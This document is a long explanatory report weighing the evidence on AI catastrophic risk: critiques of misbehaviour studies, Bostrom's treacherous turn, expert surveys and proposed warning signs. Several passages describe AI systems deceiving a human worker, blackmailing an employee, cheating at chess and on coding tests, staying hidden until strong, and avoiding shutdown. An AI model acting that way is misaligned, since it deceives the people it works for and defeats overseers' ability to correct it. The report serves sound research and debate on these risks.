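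Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in AI research. In a famous anecdote, GPT-4 hired a worker online and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a test meant to keep out machines. People who repeat it often leave out that a researcher had suggested the website and did the browsing. A study of cheating at chess defined "hacks" to include unexpected moves, which might simply have been bad moves. Summerfield and colleagues still accept its finding that OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games.

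Contrived scenarios are a further problem. In one well-known test, a model blackmailed an employee, but the researchers had removed the other ways of reaching its goal and put it under strong pressure. Such a test shows that a model can produce blackmail, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use. A menacing story may also make the behavior seem more dangerous than it is. A model ordered both to finish its sums and to shut down may waver between the two, but the same wavering would not seem threatening if the orders were to recommend two different desserts.

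Critics also object to describing models as if they had human motives. A model can play many roles, just as an actor can play a gangster without becoming one. Much of the evidence for emergent misalignment consists of violent sentences, which the model may produce because it has learned to play a villain. This would be less worrying if the role appeared only in conversation, but a model that played a villain while running a hospital's computers could still kill people.

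The criticism applies less to the better experiments. Summerfield and colleagues praise the original work on emergent misalignment for carefully testing how far the behaviour generalised. Vaid fixed the predictions in advance, compared conditions that differed by a single line, defined cheating by what the code did, and did not offer alarming transcripts as proof. But every problem contained a trap, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the rates show what makes cheating more likely, not how common it is in real offices.

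Some people reply to the critics that researchers should accept weaker evidence because the stakes are so high. Summerfield and colleagues answer that the importance of an outcome should not change anyone's judgement of how likely it is. They are right about that, but people can still sensibly act on weak evidence, as when they evacuate a building because of a faint smell of gas.

### Good behaviour as false comfort

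The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that even a long record of good behaviour could mislead us. In an excerpt published as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagines decades in which driverless trucks and military drones sometimes make fatal mistakes. Making them smarter reduces the accidents, so people reasonably conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then build a general AI and test it in a closed environment, where it behaves better and better. They let it out, with disastrous results.

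Nick Bostrom writes that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous", and he calls this reversal the treacherous turn. A weak system with bad goals has a reason to cooperate, since people would otherwise correct it or switch it off. That reason disappears once the system is strong enough that nobody can stop it.

The argument does not depend on deceit. Bostrom also imagines an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. While it is weak, it can do this only by giving helpful answers and earning money. Later it can put electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain, which achieves the goal more reliably. Its goal never changes, and it may never have misled anyone. A boat agent too clumsy to use the lagoon might likewise have had to race properly, and its developers would have thought it well behaved.

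This version is more convincing because it requires only an imperfect goal and a new option, and CoastRunners shows that both can occur together. The deceitful version also requires a system that understands its own situation and plans far ahead.

### Can anything count against the danger?

If bad behaviour is evidence of danger and good behaviour might be a trick, it can seem that nothing would reassure people who share Bostrom's view. Danaher's *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* compares Bostrom's argument to a defence of belief in God. When critics point to suffering that seems pointless, some believers reply that humans cannot know whether it is. Bostrom similarly argues that we cannot conclude an AI is safe because it seems safe.

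Danaher thinks this idea could lead in two opposite directions. If we applied it to every AI, we would have to suspect that IBM's quiz-playing Watson was biding its time. That is absurd, so perhaps we should revise the idea and go on trusting careful tests. But if we cannot judge what a superintelligence would do, we should be even more worried than Bostrom and stop all AI research. Danaher concludes that the debate needs a better standard for deciding which possibilities to take seriously.

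That standard depends partly on a system's ability, because one like Watson, which could not plan anything, could not plan a betrayal. The rest depends on probability. Suppose a developer thinks a new system has a 50% chance of being safe, a 40% chance of being dangerous in a way that tests would reveal, and a 10% chance of being dangerous but behaving well in every test. If the system passes every test, the developer can rule out the second possibility, and the chance that it is safe rises to 50/60, or about 83%. Passing more tests of the same kind, however many, would not raise that chance further.

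So good behaviour is real but limited evidence, and the dispute is about how large that 10% should be. Barnett and colleagues think it should be tiny. They point out that a colleague who brings homemade biscuits to the office could be a poisoner, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence. The comparison is a little too reassuring, since we know a great deal about what colleagues usually want and have no experience of strong AI. Still, anyone who thinks the figure is large needs to give a reason.

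Barnett and colleagues argue that the theory in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes no testable predictions about systems weaker than superintelligence. They also say that the faults the book cites, such as blackmail and cheating on coding tasks, are poor evidence of alien motives because they are rare and recognisably human. But the opposite claim, that strong AI will be safe, is just as hard to test on weak systems. Both sides need to say in advance which results would change their minds.

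A steady fall in reward hacking as models become more capable would be evidence against the danger, especially if it occurred on tasks that have no honest solution and that developers did not train for. The fall would have to continue over several generations, because a well-behaved model may have a worse successor. It would also be evidence against the danger if emergent misalignment stopped growing with model size. A rise in either problem would strengthen the case for extrapolating from weak systems to strong ones.

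Researchers can also create a fault deliberately, correct it, and see whether the correction lasts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026), for example, found that a corrected model could look aligned on standard questions yet still misbehave in contexts that resembled its original training. If corrections held in every context that independent testers tried, that would be good evidence against the danger.

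Only a different kind of evidence could reduce the 10% that behavioural tests cannot reach. Vaid tried a simple version by measuring activity inside a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B. On a scale where 0 represents an agent working alone and 1 represents an agent told that cheating was allowed, agents that saw a cheat labelled as accepted scored 0.49, and agents that saw it without a label scored 0.35. The margins of error overlap, so this method is still far too crude to reveal a hidden goal. A better method would have to find faults that researchers had planted in large models, without being told where to look, before anyone could trust it when it found nothing.

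## Do experts think the risk is greater when they see AI improve?

If progress in weak AI is a sign of danger, the people who follow it most closely should grow more worried as it speeds up. Katja Grace and her colleagues at the research group AI Impacts have collected some evidence on this by repeatedly asking AI researchers, since 2016, when machines will outperform people and how badly that might end. The dates the researchers predict have changed much more than how worried they are.

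### Thirteen years sooner, but no more dangerous

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the largest of these surveys, from October 2023, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They wrote to people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, offered them $50 each, and got 2,778 responses, or 15% of working addresses. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), a demanding version of strong AI, defined as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

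The combined forecast gave HLMI an even chance of being feasible by 2047. The forecast date had been 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, so it moved only one year earlier in six years, then 13 years earlier in little more than a year. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the last two surveys.

Grace and colleagues also asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% in both 2022 and 2023. In another question, respondents assumed that HLMI would exist and divided 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The average probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. The 2022 survey covered only two of the six venues, but in 2023 researchers from those two held much the same views as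 the rest.

AI Impacts ran the next survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the survey's main results, and the table compares them with the earlier ones. The risk columns show answers to the question about extinction or loss of power.

| Survey | Even chance of HLMI by | Median risk | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
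| 2022 | 2060 | 5% | 15.7% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 5% | 16.2% |
| 2024 | 2042 | 10% | 18.3% |

The median doubled in 2024, but the average rose by only about two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few more answers push the share giving at least 10% past half. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a risk of at least 10%, depending on the wording, and in 2024, 51% did. The median also stayed the same in the year when the predicted HLMI date moved by 13 years, and doubled in the year when the date moved by five.

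Older surveys suggest the average has been fairly stable for longer. In 2013 Müller and Bostrom asked the 100 most cited AI authors a similar question about the long-run effect of HLMI, which they defined less strictly. The 29 who replied put the chance of existential catastrophe at 8% on average, close to the 9% average in 2023, even though AlphaGo and ChatGPT came out in between. Even in the 1972 poll of computer scientists, about half of those who answered a question about machines taking over human affairs called the risk negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial.

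Researchers' expectations of what would follow HLMI have hardly changed either. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would become explosive within two years of HLMI.

None of these surveys covers the events of 2025 and 2026, so they can't show how researchers reacted to the Olympiad gold medals or the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A November 2026 survey suggests that opinion has since shifted. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, only 35% of Grace's respondents thought slower progress would be best for humanity, while 38% preferred faster progress. The questions and samples differ, so the size of the change is uncertain. Someone might also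 want to slow down because the same risk is closer, without thinking it has grown.

### Why a nearer date may leave the risk unchanged

The risk of a catastrophe from strong AI this century is the product of two probabilities:

risk by 2100 = chance that strong AI arrives by 2100 × chance of catastrophe if it does

Suppose someone thinks strong AI would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it were built. If a run of successes raises their estimate of the chance that it will be built from 70% to 90%, the overall risk rises only from 7% to 9%. AI Impacts' main question had no deadline, so a researcher who had always expected strong AI eventually had no reason to change their answer just because it might come sooner. A nearer date makes a large difference only if an early arrival is itself more dangerous, for instance because people have had less time to prepare.

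When asked directly, experts say the risk is greater if AI improves faster. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public, and "superforecasters", who are generalists with outstanding records at short-range prediction. In May and June 2026, it asked them about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. According to its report, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress is slow until 2030, and 10% if it is rapid. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt.

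In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Most news moves a forecaster only part of the way between them. Suppose, ignoring intermediate scenarios, that an expert doubles the chance of the rapid scenario from 20% to 40%. If the risk by 2100 is 10% in the rapid scenario and 2% in the slow one, the overall risk rises from 3.6% (0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%) to 5.2%. Someone who answers in round numbers would probably write 5% both times.

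The institute's panel is also useful because the same people answer repeatedly, so a change in the results can't come from a change in who replied. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters forecast how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes are modest for nine months of fast progress. The panel answered before AI's most famous results in mathematics and before the AI Futures Project moved its own forecast to 2027.

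### A tournament and its score

People might settle disagreements about the risk by seeing whose forecasts of AI progress come true. The Forecasting Research Institute set up such a test in 2022, when it brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

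By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI, but the superforecasters had done so more badly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the scores on four AI tests are as follows:

| AI result | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
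| MMLU (questions on many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts' figure for the Olympiad was close to the 8% that Paul Christiano gave in his bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The experts were too hopeful about climate technology, more so than the superforecasters. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Some of the experts' success with AI may therefore have come from expecting technology in general to advance quickly, so it doesn't by itself show that their greater worry about the risk deserves more trust.

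The institute also compared individuals and found almost no correlation between their accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risk. But most of the 38 questions were not about AI, and someone who is good at predicting the price of hydrogen may know little about AI. A test with hundreds of AI questions might reveal a link.

A separate forecasting exercise gives a little support to people who worry about AI risk. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, three-quarters of the participants thought there was more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to an extremely bad outcome. The participants' median forecasts for tests related to AI research in 2025 were mostly accurate. So people can be alarmed about the distant future without exaggerating what will happen in the next year, although the result doesn't show that less worried people would have made worse forecasts.

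### Looking for evidence that would change minds

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, and asked them to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. According to the institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the concerned group, all specialists, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

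Weeks of reading and argument hardly changed either side's views. One of the most useful questions they found for narrowing the disagreement was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer to one of the top questions would close only about 5% of the gap on average, or one percentage point out of 20.

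The gap is hard to close because a sceptic would need very strong evidence to go from 0.12% to 20%. The evidence would have to be about 200 times more probable if the catastrophe is coming than if it is not (a likelihood ratio of 200). Evidence with a ratio of 6 would raise a probability of 10% to 40%, but it would raise 0.12% only to 0.7%. A sceptic can therefore treat a new result as strong evidence of danger, update correctly, and still look complacent to the other group.

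According to Vox's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be* (2024), the main disagreements were about the long-term future and who bears the burden of proof. If extinction is an extraordinary claim, its supporters need extraordinary evidence, but if building something smarter than people is obviously dangerous, the builders have to show that it is safe. Seeing an AI prove a theorem doesn't help decide which of these starting points is right.

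The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. These outcomes are broader than existential catastrophe, which probably explains some of the agreement. But many sceptics also seem to expect that any serious harm would come slowly. The dispute is therefore partly about how soon harm would come, on a scale of centuries, and few results from the 2020s could settle it.

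### Tools and agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*, asked 111 AI experts which claims they accepted. Their answers formed two clusters. Experts in the first see AI as a tool without goals of its own, believe people can always turn it off, and think talk of catastrophe is overstated. Experts in the second believe advanced AI will develop a drive to preserve itself and think researchers should take catastrophic risks seriously.

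Of all the respondents, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and Field found this belief highly correlated with the others. Safety researchers and academics disagreed slightly more about control than about timing. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), safety researchers averaged 1.9 and academics 3.2 on the claim that AGI is too far away. On the claim that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, they averaged 1.3 and 2.9.

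Only about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme, so those averages are rough. The respondents were also less divided than the two clusters suggest. While 43% thought that catastrophic risks were generally overstated, 77% thought that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth of the sample held both views.

Field also found that the least concerned experts knew the least about safety research. Of the whole sample, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same means, such as avoiding shutdown. Field infers that teaching these concepts would help the discussion. It may help, but people who are already worried have more reason to learn the concepts, so not knowing them may be a result of being unconcerned as well as a cause.

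The interviews that Field and colleagues held in August and September 2025 are more informative about milestones. Of the 25 researchers, 17 described much the same path, in which AI becomes very good at programming, then takes over parts of AI research, and finally runs whole research projects without people. Four of them suggested following AI's time horizon, from one or two hours at the time to 40 hours or more. Their predictions diverged only after the point where AI develops AI on its own. If AI passed a milestone on the shared path, they would all learn that this point was near, but not what would happen next.

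Twenty of the 25 participants counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. This share is probably far higher than it would be among researchers in general, because the team invited people who had written about self-improving AI or whom earlier participants had recommended, and only 25 of the 182 took part.

A milestone of this kind does affect how fast forecasters expect AI to improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. AI forecasting experts put it at 20% and superforecasters at 8%. The estimate rose to 18% when forecasters assumed that AI was outperforming human researchers on month-long projects.

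### How the asking shapes the answers

Small changes in wording can shift these numbers more than years of progress do. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when every occupation would be fully automatable, which sounds much like HLMI. The combined answer was 2116, 69 years later than the date for HLMI. They also asked about HLMI itself in two ways. Respondents who were given a probability and asked for the year put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who were given a year and asked for the probability put it 34 years away. The 13-year shift is smaller than that difference, but it is still informative, and more reliable than the dates themselves, because Grace's team used both methods in both years.

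Risk estimates are even more sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were almost six orders of magnitude lower when the graduates saw the odds of other unlikely events for comparison. Wording may affect AI researchers less because they are more used to small probabilities, but we still can't infer much from the difference between 5% and 10%.

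Survey results also depend on who chooses to answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people at a Harvard event on the subject gave an average risk of 50.5% before it began. AI researchers had given an average of 16.2% on the question from which theirs was adapted. Grace's surveys avoid the worst of this problem. The invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and just 10% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. But researchers in industry, who often see new systems first, were only 61% as likely to reply as the average person invited.

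Experts also hear what other experts think. AI Impacts' *FAQ* notes that its first survey was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017, so later respondents may have known what their colleagues had said. In September 2026, several well-known researchers publicly backed an Anthropic researcher's warning about extinction. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that one of them, Christiano, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. The researchers' agreement is strong evidence if they all reached this view from their own knowledge of recent systems, but much weaker evidence if each was partly persuaded by the others, and outsiders can't tell which happened.

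### How much depends on the pace

The panel's risk estimates differed fivefold between slow and rapid progress, which is the best available measure of how much the pace matters. That difference is large enough to affect policy, but the estimates of the concerned and sceptical groups of 2023 differed by a factor of about 170. Even if one group expected slow progress and the other rapid progress, most of their disagreement would remain. The comparison is loose because the two studies defined catastrophe differently and questioned different people. Still, it fits Sarma and colleagues' observation that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often disagree about both timelines and risk.

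Most of the remaining disagreement seems to be about whether people could control strong AI and how much evidence a claim of catastrophe needs. Progress in weak AI is mainly evidence about when strong AI will arrive. If it will arrive in 2030 instead of 2060, an expert who thinks that controlling it will take decades of research has good reason to fear it more, but an expert who is sure that people can always switch off a misbehaving machine has little reason to.

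## Will there be a clear warning before strong AI arrives?

Experts disagree widely about the risks. If an unmistakable sign of strong AI will appear while there is still time to prepare, people can wait for it instead of reading much into a victory at Go or a new theorem. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that no such sign will come. Other researchers have tried to find one, and some of the signs they chose had appeared by the end of 2026.

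### The smoke-filled room

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room, then released smoke through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it. When three students sat together, someone reported it in only three of eight groups, although the smoke became thick enough to make them cough. If each of the three had been as likely to report it as a lone student, regardless of the others, someone would have done so in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Only 10% of students who sat with two actors pretending not to care reported the smoke.

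*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) uses the experiment to explain what a fire alarm is for. Each student tries to look calm while checking how the others are reacting, and sees only other people trying to look calm. Smoke coming from under a door is much better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, since most alarms are false. But everyone hears the alarm and knows that everyone else has heard it, so anyone can leave without looking foolish.

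He suspected that many people who say they need more evidence about AGI are waiting for this kind of permission. His test was to imagine that everyone agreed AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years, and agreed on what to do about it. If acting would then feel much easier, uncertainty about the date was not what had been stopping them.

When the danger is plain, people are less passive than the smoke experiment suggests. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites a review of many experiments in which the presence of others did not discourage people from helping in violent or dangerous emergencies, and sometimes encouraged them. In security-camera footage of public aggression from three countries, at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten incidents. Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends on the danger from AI staying ambiguous, as the smoke was in the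 experiment.

### Why Yudkowsky expected no agreement

Yudkowsky thought every sign would be ambiguous because people are unsure how much intelligence a task requires. The first impressive tasks that machines master tend to be the ones that need less intelligence than everyone thought. Each success is therefore evidence about both AI and the task, and a sceptic can always say it mostly shows that the task was easier than expected.

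He also doubted that experts would see strong AI coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he produced one. If people leading the work can be so wrong, researchers outside the leading project are even less likely to know that success is close.

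In 2017 the heads of AI laboratories often argued that AGI was far away because they did not know how to build it, their work was extremely difficult, and their systems lacked common sense. Yudkowsky replied that all of this would remain true until just before AGI arrived. He argued that nobody would know how to build AGI until someone worked it out. Work at the frontier would still feel difficult, because companies pay experts to do what is currently difficult, even though one graduate student can do in a week roughly what the whole field could do five years earlier. And he thought a system that no longer seemed to lack common sense might already be AGI.

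Yudkowsky once asked a panel of famous researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. They named a robot that could put away the dishes without breaking any, and a score of 80–90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a machine can work out what a word like "it" refers to. Yudkowsky concluded that confident claims that AGI was decades away did not come from any real model of progress, since such a model should easily rule some things out for the next two years.

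Yudkowsky's historical examples are hand-picked, so they show that a great invention can surprise its own inventors but not how often it does. He may also have asked too much of a warning. People install a fire alarm in advance and agree to leave when it rings, and his argument doesn't rule out governments or companies doing something similar for AI. He complained that nobody had described such an alarm along with how much time it would leave and which projects should begin only after it rang.

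### Canaries

In 2020 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, proposed warning signs for strong AI in *MIT Technology Review*. He called them canaries, after the birds that miners took underground to detect poisonous gas. He excluded victories at Go because people had framed the problem and designed the solution. He also excluded the full Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in conversation, because he thought a machine that passed it would already have reached human level.

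He proposed four early warning signs of strong AI: AI that formulates its own learning problems, self-driving cars that drive at a human level, AI doctors, and a voice assistant that can hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic. He wrote that after any of these appeared, there would be "ample time" to design robust off-switches and decide which lines AI must not cross.

*Response to Oren Etzioni*, which reprints the article with a critic's objections, accepts most of the canaries as signs that human-level AI is close, but argues that they would therefore not leave ample time. A forum post from the same week, *new article from oren etzioni*, points out that nobody could deploy driverless cars and AI doctors widely without first solving limited versions of the safety problem. Warning signs that depend on such safety work will tend to come late.

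Etzioni chose his canaries by intuition. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, proposed a more systematic method. They thought expert surveys produced dates without explaining why the experts disagreed, and that projects tracking AI progress gave little guidance on which advances mattered most.

In their method, researchers first ask experts what current AI cannot do, and turn each limitation into a milestone. The experts then draw a map with an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on the first would allow progress on the second. Finally, they look for "canaries", which are milestones with many outgoing arrows or bottlenecks that block the only route to something important. A milestone with many arrows is informative when AI reaches it, because many other advances may follow. A true bottleneck is also informative before AI reaches it, because the abilities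 that depend on it cannot arrive first.

To illustrate the method, Cremer and Whittlestone used interviews with 25 experts about what kept machine learning from matching an average adult at economically relevant tasks. They drew the map themselves and called it far from definitive. One chain of arrows ran from handling abstract concepts, to accounting for things one cannot observe, to reasoning about causes. They picked out three possible canaries:

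- representing the parts of a situation separately, so that a system can recombine them, as when a reader distinguishes "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog"
- storing, recognising and reusing knowledge flexibly
- using concepts for things that are not visible in a scene, such as a person's intentions.

Some researchers proposed separate representations in neural networks as a warning sign because they expected grammar, mathematical reasoning and other skills to depend on them. Language models now write grammatically and prove famous theorems. Either training gave the models these representations without anyone announcing it, or the skills never depended on them. The sign gave no useful warning in either case. Abilities inside a neural network are hard to observe, so even a correct map of them may be of little use as a warning.

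Cremer and Whittlestone also anticipated that one ability might unlock the next too quickly for anyone to prepare, and that a good map of the milestones could help researchers reach them sooner. They still preferred an imperfect map to the private guesses that people would otherwise rely on. They suggested a low threshold for what counts as a canary, because missing a real warning could be much worse than wasting some attention on a false alarm.

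### Etzioni's canaries at the end of 2026

AI has clearly reached conversation, one of Etzioni's four canaries. In 2020 he told Amazon's Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do, but Alexa couldn't answer. A comment on *Response to Oren Etzioni* noted that OpenAI's GPT-2 had already raised the best score for a language model on Winograd schemas from 63% to 71%, compared with about 92% for people. Within three years of Etzioni's article, chatbots were discussing almost any topic with millions of people.

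Many people did react. AI researchers brought their forecasts for strong AI forward by 13 years, and within a year of ChatGPT's release the British and American governments had announced institutes to test advanced models. But progress was slow on the tasks for which Etzioni had expected ample time. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) noted that these institutes assessed models only before public release and could not track those that companies used internally. They also noted that international scientists had proposed a red line in 2024 that no AI should improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, but it was still unclear what would count as meaningful approval.

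AI has only partly learned to formulate its own learning problems. Etzioni's example was a person who wants to drive, decides to practise at weekends, notices that parallel parking is going badly, and works on that. AI agents now do much of the work at the leading companies, but people still chose the research goals in August 2026, and METR's staff found no use for the AI tests that models designed.

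The AI doctor is the hardest canary to judge. Etzioni wanted a system that could interview patients, consider complications and consult other doctors. These all take conversation and reasoning, at which general-purpose models have improved enormously. But he also wanted it to cope with a wide range of tasks and unexpected circumstances. That is difficult to establish from good results on particular cases, because the models' abilities are jagged. It is fair to call this canary partly reached as well.

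### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have come further than many sceptics expected, and their remaining faults are the kind Etzioni described. Waymo offered rides in five cities in November 2025. A year later it operated in 15 metropolitan areas, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week across all its markets. By its own figures, its cars have 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries than human drivers.

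Yet these cars make mistakes that a learner probably wouldn't. On 5 November, three of them drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all five markets that had them but kept operating on city streets.

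Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. It paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents and resumed them in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). In between, it recalled nearly 3,900 cars, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. From the beginning of October, 11 cars entered closed freeway lanes, three of them on 9 November, three days after Waymo had changed where its cars could drive to avoid such closures. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that Waymo responded by recalling about 4,500 cars. It adds that the cars request help from remote human operators in ambiguous situations, but this is not always enough when conditions change suddenly on a fast road.

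Etzioni said that this canary would collapse only when AI achieved human-level driving. Waymo's cars already have a better injury record than human drivers, but they are worse at coping with a row of traffic cones. The condition has therefore been partly met, and it has turned out to be less informative than Etzioni hoped. He thought driving would require machines to handle unpredictable people and situations. Waymo has carried millions of passengers with a specialised system that relies on detailed maps made in advance, so part of the lesson is that ordinary driving needs less general intelligence than it seemed to. Yudkowsky predicted that impressive tasks would turn out this way.

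The authorities acted on the warning signs, but treated them as a matter of road safety. California imposed its ban six days after the cars entered the construction zone. The hazard was specific, the state could change Waymo's permit, and Waymo must show it has corrected the faults before the state lifts the ban. No American agency has comparable power over the development of strong AI.

### RAND's triggers

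In early 2026 Sarma and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND, advised governments and other decision-makers to agree on observable developments that would make them reconsider their plans. Their two examples, which would be closer to strong AI, were AI completing multiweek software projects on its own and AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. If either happened, people who expected strong AI to take a long time should revise their assumptions.

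Whether AI has passed the first trigger depends on how often it has to succeed. Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of about 16 hours in the spring of 2026. On the curve that roughly fits its results, its chance of completing a two-week project, or 80 hours of human work, is

p = 1 / (1 + 80/16) = 1/6 ≈ 17%

If one demonstration is enough, AI had probably passed the trigger by the spring. If it has to succeed half the time, its time horizon must double another 2.3 times, which would take until early 2027 at one doubling every four months. This calculation goes beyond the range in which METR considers its measurements reliable. The horizon for real work also appears to be much shorter, at a little over two hours in October according to OpenAI's internal figures. At one doubling every five months, agents there would not reach two weeks until around the end of 2028.

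The second trigger is even harder to apply, because Sarma and colleagues do not say how to measure a percentage of research. Clymer and colleagues give a more precise definition, under which AI automates "most" research at a company once losing its AI agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. The AI Futures Project estimates that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, which allows a rough check. Without AI, the company would work at 1/1.7, or 59%, of its present pace, a loss of 41%. Anthropic has therefore not reached the threshold if half the staff could do only half the work, but it has if they could still do 70% of it because large teams duplicate work and wait for the same computers.

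Well-informed people can disagree about whether AI has crossed even a carefully defined threshold. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge this problem and warn against treating their indicators as trip wires for an automatic response. They note that AI had already passed professional examinations and mastered tests meant to last for years, and that no single milestone had changed policy dramatically. Clymer and colleagues similarly describe their thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action".

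This caution is reasonable, but it gives up the main advantage of an alarm, that people know in advance how they will respond. Some of RAND's other indicators have since moved a long way without settling the argument. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues recorded that the best models were well below expert level on FrontierMath and had limited ability to perform complex operations in sensitive areas such as cybersecurity. By September, GPT-6 Astra had almost mastered the hardest tier of FrontierMath and crossed OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

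### Alarm or continued disagreement?

Much of 2026 resembles a scenario that Yudkowsky sketched in 2017, although he called it implausibly specific. He imagined a flood of papers in which AI solved fundamental problems faster and faster, until even some sober sceptics admitted that AGI might be only 10 or 15 years away. Others would still object that no AI could write computer science papers or hold a sensible conversation. A flood of such results came in mathematics, and well-informed forecasters still disagree about whether strong AI will arrive around 2027 or 2040. Critics no longer say that AI can't hold a sensible conversation, but they can still point out that expert reviewers rejected the AI research papers that agents wrote for Kapoor and colleagues.

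He was less accurate in predicting that the heads of major AI research groups would keep dismissing fears of catastrophe until the end. Yann LeCun still dismisses them, but in September OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic joined other leading researchers in warning about an intelligence explosion. More than half of the AI researchers surveyed in November favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced AI development. Someone who says today that strong AI may be near will meet disagreement but is unlikely to be ridiculed.

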